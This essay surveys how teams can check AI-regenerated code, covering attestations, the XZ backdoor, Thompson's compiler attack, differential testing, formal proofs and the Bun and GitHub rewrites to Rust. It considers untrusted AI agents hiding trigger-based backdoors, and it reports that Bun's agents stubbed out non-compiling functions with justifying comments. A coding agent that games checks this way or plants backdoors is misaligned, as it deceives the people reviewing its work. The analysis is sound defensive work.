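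The arithmetic supports Yegge. Finding one bad commit among 150 takes up to eight builds. Run one after another, they take four hours, and his agents produce about 29 more commits in that time. Finding several faults in the same batch would take longer. A test that fails at random can also start a search when no commit is at fault, and tianpan.co's *The merge queue is the new bottleneck* (2026) argues that such tests, more than bad code, determine how often a search starts.

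Julien Danjou sells merge queues, which test changes and let them into the main branch only if they pass, and he tells readers to discount his opinion accordingly. He accepts that testing one change at a time is hopeless at this volume. In *Merge queues built for humans*, he had already recommended testing changes in batches and bisecting the failures. He objects that Yegge has discarded the information that makes repairs easier. Before the merge, each change belongs to an agent with a goal and a plan. Afterwards, the agents have finished, and the swarm still has to find the change that broke the build, but with less information, because it has to work out what 150 agents were trying to do.

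Danjou proposes that the merge queue find the faulty change before the merge and return it, with the failed test, to the agent that wrote it. No merge queue does this yet, including his own, and he admits that it wouldn't help when several changes are reasonable separately but contradict each other. Yegge works alone, so a broken main branch doesn't stop other people's work, as it would in a larger team.

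Danjou's argument is persuasive for teams, but he overstates how much Yegge loses. Git still keeps each commit, with its author and message, when 150 are merged at once, unless someone combines them into one. LinearB's hosts also say that Yegge's agents still work in separate pull requests. If the team has saved the sessions too, a repairing agent can look up what the original agent intended. This may be the best use for transcripts, since an agent can search a long one much faster than a person can. Danjou gives no repair times for either approach, so it is unclear how much time this saves.

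For a regenerated module, attribution is easy but less useful. One agent wrote all 600 lines, so identifying it hardly narrows the search for a fault. Sending the fault back to that agent may not help either if it correctly followed an incomplete specification.

### What signed records prove

Someone who wants to hide sabotage could also falsify the records. An attestation, a signed statement about how someone made or checked a piece of software, makes this harder. In-toto, an open framework for attestations, identifies each file by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. The project's owner lists the steps from source code to release and the people or machines allowed to perform each one. Whoever performs a step signs the hashes of the files that went in and came out.

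A user can then check that an authorised key signed every step and that nobody altered a file between steps. The signatures don't prove that the work within a step was honest. If an authorised builder adds a backdoor, or a thief uses the builder's key, the hashes and signatures will still match.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of standards for how well a project protects its software and the records about it. Its build track covers building release files from source code, and its newer source track covers changes to the source.

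| Level | Build track | Source track |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the project built the file | Source code under version control |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Permanent history, with a record for each new version |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds and protects its signing keys | Continuous technical enforcement of the project's rules |
| 4 | – | Review of every change by two trusted people |

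A valid record at build level 3 is strong evidence that a particular service built a file from a particular version of the source, but not that the source was harmless. Source level 4 adds evidence that two people approved each change, but they could approve a 1,200-line diff of a regenerated module without reading it. Common security audits have the same limitation. According to Randall's *Someone still has to sign it*, these audits require one named person on the change and another on the approval, regardless of who or what wrote the code.

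Reproducible builds reduce the need to trust whoever built the software. A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source, tools and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical file. If several independent parties rebuild a release and all get the published file, an attacker who controlled only one of their machines can't have added anything to it. Comparing the files wouldn't reveal a backdoor in the source or in the tools they share, because it would appear in every copy.

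### The XZ backdoor

The backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools used by most Linux systems, shows why the distinction matters. An attacker using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years becoming a trusted maintainer. In early 2024, Jia Tan released two versions as archives containing a build script that was not in the public repository. During the build, the script extracted hidden code from files that looked like test data and added it to a library. On some systems, this would have let the attacker run commands remotely. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor in March while investigating logins that took half a second too long.

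Jia Tan's signatures on the archives were valid. Anyone who reviewed only the repository would have missed the script that activated the backdoor. Comparing the archives with the repository would have exposed it, but such archives normally contain generated files that aren't in the repository, so a difference was not suspicious in itself. Reviewers of regenerated code have a similar problem, because they can miss a harmful difference among many expected ones.

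A SLSA record from a trusted build service could have shown that the archives didn't come straight from the repository, if users had required one. But Jia Tan also had permission to change the repository. The disguised test files were already there, and Jia Tan could have added the script too, although other people would then have had a chance to see it in a diff. Reproducing the build from the published archives would not have helped, because every rebuild would have included the backdoor.

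With regenerated code, a team would also need an attestation that a certain model produced certain source files from a certain specification and prompt. For each commit, the open-source tool agentdiff already signs a record of the agent, the model, part of the prompt and the lines written. It needs no server, so a dishonest developer who controls the signing key could presumably sign a false record. *Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026) proposes a draft format that combines such line records with the full session.

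A trustworthy attestation of this kind would help against a person who changes the code after the agent has written it. It would not help if the agent added harmful code or an attacker had tampered with the specification, because the attestation would still correctly identify where the harmful code came from.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson described how a backdoor could survive even when all the source code is clean. An attacker modifies a compiler so that whenever it compiles the login program, it adds code that accepts a secret password. The attacker also makes the compiler insert both modifications whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The attacker then installs this compiler and restores the original source code. Every new version of the compiler built with the installed one still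 contains the backdoor, but a reviewer who reads every line of source finds nothing wrong.

David A. Wheeler published a way to detect this in 2005, called diverse double-compiling. Let s be the compiler's source code and C the suspect compiler, which its developers built by having an earlier copy of C compile s. The method uses T, an unrelated compiler, in two steps:

C₁ = T(s)

C₂ = C₁(s)

C₁ and C contain different machine instructions because T translates programs differently. But if nobody has tampered with C, both do exactly what s describes, so they should produce the same output when they compile s, and C₂ should match C bit for bit. If it does, C contains nothing that isn't in s, provided that T doesn't have the same hidden backdoor. T can have plenty of other faults. A mismatch needs investigating. People still have to review s, because a backdoor written openly in s would pass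 the test.

The method doesn't carry over directly to a language model because it relies on the source code determining exactly what an honest compiler will produce. A specification doesn't do that, so two honest models will normally write different programs from it, and a mismatch isn't evidence that either model is dishonest. The model itself also has no readable equivalent of s, since its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training. On the comparison between agents and compilers, Randall makes the related point that people trust compilers partly because they are deterministic and millions of people use them, whereas a change that an agent writes for one project has neither advantage.

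### What deterministic inference changes

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because it usually chooses each word at random from the likely candidates. Operators can turn off this random choice, but answers still used to vary somewhat. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times with random choice turned off and got 80 different answers.

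The researchers traced the variation to the way servers process several users' requests together. The number of requests affects the order in which the server adds numbers, and because computers round the results, a different order can give a slightly different total. Occasionally this changes a word, and the rest of the answer changes with it. After the researchers made the order independent of the number of requests, all 1,000 answers were identical. In their speed test, the corrected version took about 60% longer than the original. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running models, have since added deterministic modes.

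This makes something like a reproducible build possible for regenerated code. An outsider with the same model, software, settings and prompt could run the model again and check whether it produces the same files. A match would rule out changes made after generation, as well as a false claim about which model wrote the code. But a model that inserts a backdoor would insert the same one again, so a match wouldn't show that the model was trustworthy.

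Agents are harder to rerun than single prompts because what they do next depends on web pages, test results and other things that may have changed. A complete record would need everything the agent received. Outsiders also can't rerun a closed model unless its owner still offers that exact version. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends recording the model used for each prompt and prefers open-weight models because they are more transparent.

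Deterministic inference doesn't make two different models write the same program, so Wheeler's comparison still doesn't work. The nearest equivalent would be to have an unrelated model write a second program from the same specification, then compare what the two programs do. For hardware designs, *VeriLadder* had a tool that could confirm equivalence. For most software, people would have to choose which behaviour to compare, and the comparison wouldn't reveal that the shop's guard was missing if both programs lacked it.

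## What can people check instead of the diff?

When the diff of a regenerated module is too large to help, the most useful check is usually to run the old and new programs on the same inputs and see where their behavior differs. In the shop example, this could reveal the missing guard against double charging even if everyone had forgotten about it. Tests, formal proof and review of the specification can catch many other faults, but they depend on someone knowing what the program must do. All of these checks are weaker against a saboteur, who can look for a fault they don't cover.

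### Reviewing changes to the specification

A team that regenerates its code can keep the specification under version control and review the specification's diff instead of the code's. In the shop example, only one word would change, from "three" to "five". The reviewer could concentrate on whether five retries is a good idea, and wouldn't need to be a programmer.

Tërnava (2026), in *Where Did the Variability Go?*, applies this to product lines, which are families of similar programs with different features. One specification file lists the possible features and the variants that include them. An AI model then writes each variant separately:

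Aⱼ = G(S, vⱼ, Π, L)

The language model generates each variant's code from the specification, that variant's list of features, and a fixed prompt with coding rules. If an edit changes only one variant's feature list, the team regenerates only that variant's code. The other variants keep the code that people have already tested and used.

When code is regenerated from a specification, people can check the specification's version history, which records the changes. Every new program also has to compile and pass its tests. Tërnava demonstrated this approach with three variants of wc, a small Unix tool that counts lines and words. Giving one variant an option to report the longest line took a single edit to the specification.

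Any line in the regenerated variant may still change. For larger programs, Tërnava suggests giving the model the existing code and the specification's diff so it can make a targeted update. That would restore much of what reviewers like about a patch, but Tërnava did not try it because the wc variants were so small. The demonstration covered only one family of programs, and a person still had to check that the code matched the listed features.

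One of Tërnava's rules would work against the shop. It requires every part of the generated code to correspond to a feature in the specification, which helps keep out code nobody requested. But the guard against double charging isn't in the specification, so applying the rule strictly would keep it out too.

Reviewing the specification is a good way to catch a bad request, such as the proposal to treat an order as paid if the bank takes more than two seconds to reply. It doesn't show whether the agent followed the specification. It's also a poor way to find a rule that nobody wrote down, because a reviewer who sees "three" changed to "five" has no reason to ask about lost replies. Reading the specification takes little effort, but keeping it complete may take a lot. The records for the module in Treude's paper were more than three times as long as the code.

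### Tests that the agent didn't write

If an agent misunderstands the specification and then writes both the code and its tests, the tests may confirm the misunderstanding. A test suite that existed before the regeneration avoids this problem, as long as the agent can't change it.

New tests can also be fairly independent of the code they check. In September 2026, Willison and Alex Garcia used several AI models to audit Datasette, Willison's open-source tool for publishing data. For most of the security problems they found, one person created tests that demonstrated the problem and the other implemented the fix, so two people looked at each of these problems, with agents running different models. They spent almost a week on the fixes, which is reasonable for security work but would be a lot for routine changes.

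Even independent tests may miss a fault like the shop's. It is a logic bug, which means the software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The regenerated payment function charges the customer twice, returns "paid" and exits normally, so a tool that looks for crashes would find nothing wrong.

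To catch the fault, someone has to state the implicit rule explicitly. A test could run the function on all 127 possible sequences of bank outcomes and check that no order has more than one successful charge. It would take a few lines of code and would also check every later regeneration. But only someone who had thought about lost replies would write it, or build a stand-in bank that loses them. An AI model might suggest the rule. Anthropic tried four ways of using models to find logic bugs, and the simplest ones worked best.

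### Running the old and new programs side by side

In differential testing, a team sends the same inputs to the old and new programs and compares what they do. The inputs can come from real use or from a random generator. The old program supplies the expected answers, so nobody has to write them down or even know them. This makes differential testing the best available check for behaviour that people have forgotten.

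The team has to decide what to compare. Suppose the shop tests both payment functions against a stand-in bank that approves the charge, refuses it, or charges the card and loses the reply, each with a probability of one third. If the first reply is lost, the old function asks the bank whether it has already charged the order and returns "paid". The regenerated function charges the card again, up to five more times, and has a 1 − (2/3)⁵ ≈ 87% chance of getting an approval and also returning "paid". Comparing only the returned values would therefore miss most of the double charges, so the shop also has to compare the number of charges.

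If it does, 1,000 random orders would give roughly these results:

| Behaviour of the two functions | Orders |
|---|---|
| The same | 494 |
| Different, because a reply got lost | 494 |
| Different, because the bank refused four times | 12 |

The 12 orders differ because the shop wanted more retries, so the differences aren't faults. A person has to look at each kind of difference and decide whether the new requirement explains it. That's easy here, but a large module could produce hundreds of kinds of difference. The team would have less to sort through if it rewrote the code and added the new requirement in separate steps.

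Replaying real orders is a less demanding test than using this stand-in bank. If one order in 10,000 involves a lost reply, n recorded orders have a 1 − 0.9999ⁿ chance of including at least one, which is 63% for 10,000 orders and over 99% for 50,000. The recording must also show that the reply was lost, and the stand-in bank must reproduce the loss. The shop needs a stand-in because it can't reasonably charge customers again to test its software, though building a realistic one can be expensive.

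Differential testing is much less reliable against sabotage, because a saboteur can choose a trigger that the test inputs don't include.

### Comparing several regenerated versions

A team that has no old program, or doesn't trust the one it has, can generate the code several times and compare the results. If two versions disagree, at least one is wrong or the specification is ambiguous. The comparison misses any error that the versions share, so its usefulness depends on how often they share errors.

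Suppose two versions each fail on 1% of inputs. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of inputs, or one in 10,000. The table compares independent and dependent failures on a million inputs.

| Relation between the failures | Both versions fail | Only one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 | 19,800 |
| Joint failures ten times as common | 1,000 | 18,000 |
| Always on the same inputs | 10,000 | 0 |

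In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Twenty-three of the versions gave the right answer on more than 99.9% of a million random inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 if their failures had been independent. Some of the programmers had made similar mistakes on the harder parts of the problem.

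This argues strongly against multiplying failure rates, but less strongly against comparing versions. Even when joint failures are ten times as common as independence predicts, a comparison can expose a fault on 18,000 of the million inputs in the table. Comparing separately written compilers has worked very well. By 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah had used randomly generated programs to find more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs, mostly by checking whether each program gave the same results when built with different compilers.

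Versions written by one AI model are probably less independent than versions written by 27 students. In AfterVibe, failed rebuilds from the same specification were almost as similar to each other as successful ones. Using several models should help with mistakes that only one of them makes, but not with a rule that the specification leaves out, like the shop's guard.

Comparing versions is more promising when the team distrusts one of the models. The team could permanently run two versions written by unrelated models and refuse to act when their outputs differ. Triggering a backdoor in one version would then make the outputs differ, unless the other version had the same backdoor. This avoids the main weakness of testing, which is that someone has to guess the trigger in advance. But the team has to pay to run and maintain two programs, and both must follow the specification closely enough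 that harmless differences don't keep stopping the service.

### Proving that the code meets a specification

A formal proof is a mathematical argument that a program has a certain property on every input the proof covers. A small program called a proof checker verifies each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it. Kleppmann argues that it doesn't matter if the AI writes bad proofs, because the checker will reject them and the AI will have to try again.

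Proofs used to take years of expert work, which made them impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed random inputs to part of a library to see whether it crashes. For 239 of these tests, Claude proved that no input under 64 MB could cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Testing could not establish this, because trying every possible input of just eight bytes, at a billion a second, would take almost 600 years.

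The proofs cover only the code that those test programs use, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains. They also assume a program that does only one thing at a time, running on a simplified RISC-V computer with a fixed amount of memory. They don't show that the libraries give correct answers or have no other bugs. Where Claude patched bugs, the proof applies to the corrected code, not to the version people were already using.

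The restriction to RISC-V may not last. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the type of processor in most servers. Both projects proved properties of compiled programs, so their proofs don't rely on the compiler. If a compiler like Thompson's had added a backdoor that broke the proved property, the proof would have failed.

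The Anthropic project also produced a proof closer to what a reviewer of regenerated code would want. According to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Anthropic Develops a Technique for Formally Verifying Existing Software with AI* (2026), Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, follows its published standard. If an agent rewrote that code, the team could demand a proof that the new version follows the same standard, however different the text was. But the shop's payment function has no precise public standard like zlib's.

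Nobody will read these proofs, which total about 180 million lines according to OpenNET and a billion according to Keles (2026) in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. People have to read the statements that the proofs establish and the definitions behind them. When the company Succinct used Claude to formalise a paper, it found this harder than the proofs. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* calls this work the main human bottleneck, because auditors had to read every line of the definitions and Claude's first attempts were hard to follow. The team spent most of its time making the definitions clear. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) likewise argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to writing the specification and choosing the right assumptions.

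Faults can also lie outside the part of a system that the proofs cover. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), a tester ran a program with machine-checked proofs 105 million times and found no memory errors in the application's own code. The tester did find two bugs in parts the proofs did not cover, one of them in the supporting software that every Lean program needs.

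Even a valid proof that the shop's regenerated function never crashes wouldn't rule out charging a customer twice. The shop would need to prove that no sequence of replies from the bank leads to more than one successful charge for an order. That requires a model of how the bank behaves. If the model assumes that the bank records a charge immediately, but the bank takes a few seconds, the function could still charge somebody twice. Someone who knows the bank has to check that assumption.

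A proof is the strongest check against code that misbehaves only on a rare input, because it covers every input in the model, including one that only an attacker knows. The attacker would have to do harm that the proved statement doesn't rule out. For example, a proof that no customer is charged twice doesn't rule out copying card numbers to another server.

### How Bun and GitHub checked their rewrites

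In May 2026 the developers of Bun replaced 535,496 lines of Zig code with a Rust version. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) explains how about 64 Claude agents at a time did this in 11 days for around $165,000. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so he has an interest in the result, but he is unusually open about what went wrong.

The pull request added more than a million lines, so Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing test suite. The suite is written in TypeScript, which neither version of Bun is written in, so the same tests could run on both. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. Every test had to pass on Linux, macOS and Windows before the merge, and Sumner made sure the agents hadn't skipped or deleted any.

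Two other Claude agents also reviewed each piece of code before an agent committed it. They worked separately from the agent that wrote it, and their only job was to find reasons it might not work. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced the functions that didn't compile with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. He generally preferred to fix the process that produced the code instead of fixing the code by hand.

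Sumner read a lot of the new code next to the old, though not all of it, and checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences between the two. He could do this because the agents had translated the program file by file and kept its structure. The agents could read the old code throughout, so they could copy any undocumented safeguards. The Bun translation is therefore good evidence that a close translation can work, but much weaker evidence about regenerating a program from a specification.

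By July, Bun's developers had fixed all 19 known faults that the rewrite had introduced. Most came from code that looked the same in Zig and Rust but behaved differently. In one case, a single line updated a list of files and checked the result. Zig always ran the whole line, but the Rust version left it out of the builds meant for users, so those builds skipped the update as well as the check. The developers' own builds worked normally. A person comparing the two lines could easily have approved the new one.

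Another fault arose because an agent had left a temporary value in the code. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit and crashed. The tests had all passed, presumably because none of them used that many files.

Nineteen known faults is few for a program of this size, and the new version also fixed 128 bugs present in the last Zig release. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 19 include only what people noticed within two months, and some of the 128 fixes came from work after the port. That work included 11 rounds of AI security review. Bun's developers also began testing its parsers continuously with random inputs. After 100 billion runs, this had led to about 15 more pull requests, which people reviewed.

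GitHub took a more gradual approach to replacing the software that runs its Copilot agent. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, describes a port to 800,000 lines of Rust that the company could not have afforded before coding agents. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the port took 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review. The new Rust code worked alongside the remaining TypeScript, so GitHub could keep releasing Copilot during the port. If something broke, the team could start looking for the cause in the part it had just replaced. Sumner had rejected this approach for Bun because it requires temporary code to connect the two languages.

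Toub's teammates reviewed the work, but Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that no human read all 800,000 lines. If the pull requests contained all the new code, they averaged about 6,250 lines each, far more than the 100 that Google's guide recommends. At the pace of the reviewers in di Biase's experiment, one person would need about 1,840 hours, or 46 working weeks, to read everything once. Several people could have shared the reading, but it would have used up much of the time the agents saved.

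### When people still need to read the code

Willison doesn't think this is much of a loss. He wrote in August 2026 that "eyeballing every line of code has never been the most effective way" to check a change. He thinks developers need to be able to verify an agent's work confidently, which only sometimes means reading every line. The experiments on code review partly support him, since reviewers missed about half of the ordinary faults in short changes. Reading Bun's code could not have replaced running its test suite.

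Developers of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, take a similar view. In a passage that Willison quotes, Addy Osmani, Morgan Westlee Lunt and Qing Wang say that whether a human read the code is "an imprecise proxy". They would rather ask what could go wrong with a change and which check, automated or human, is most likely to catch it. Their colleague Boris Cherny wants AI-written code to meet a higher standard than human-written code, with many tests, daily testing on random inputs, and automated reviews. These principles are sensible, but their proponents' employer benefits if customers can merge more of its agent's code.

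Böckeler is more cautious, arguing that the code still matters where faults would be serious and hard to detect. The shop's payment function is an example, because a mistake costs customers money and might go unnoticed for months. A team that followed her advice would read this function carefully even if every test passed, and might leave the colours of a help page to the tests. Willison could accept that, since he doesn't object to reading some code closely. In practice, though, it is hard to know in advance which code is dangerous.

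When code is regenerated, reading the old module may be more useful than reading the new one, because a guard missing from the new code is visible only in the old code, where a reader can ask why it is there. Before deleting a 600-line module, someone could list every check that the specification doesn't explain and look up the reasons in the commit history. At di Biase's pace, this would take about an hour and a half, plus the time to look up the reasons. The team would need to do this only once if it added the findings to the specification and tests.

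### Which checks would catch the shop's fault, or sabotage

The table compares the checks on two faults. The first is the accidental loss of the guard against double charging. The second is a backdoor, triggered only by a rare input, that an untrusted agent has hidden in the new payment function.

| Check | Missing guard | Hidden backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the specification's diff | Unlikely, unless the reviewer asks about lost replies | No, because the backdoor is only in the code |
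| Tests by someone else | Only if a test includes a lost reply and counts the charges | Only if a test happens to trigger it |
| Old and new programs side by side | Yes, if replies get lost during the test and the team compares charges | Only if an input happens to trigger it |
| Several new versions compared | No, if they all follow the same incomplete specification | Yes, if the versions run together permanently and only one has the backdoor |
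| Formal proof | Yes, if the proved statement rules out double charging | Yes, if the backdoor would violate the proved statement |

For the missing guard, the shop should start with a side-by-side test that uses a stand-in bank that sometimes loses replies. The test would work even if nobody remembered why the guard was there, and one run of a few hundred orders would almost certainly expose the fault. The shop could make that case a permanent test and add the rule to the specification given to the next agent.

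No single check in the table reliably protects against the backdoor. A person or an AI reviewer might find it by reading the code, but even the best agent on CRBugBench missed more than a quarter of ordinary bugs, and a saboteur would try to hide this one. An attestation could identify the agent that wrote the function, but not the backdoor in it. A proof would completely rule out certain kinds of harm, so it is worth the effort for the few rules that matter most, such as never accepting an order without a charge. The shop can also limit the damage without finding the backdoor. If the payment function can connect only to the bank, it can't send card numbers directly to anyone else's server.
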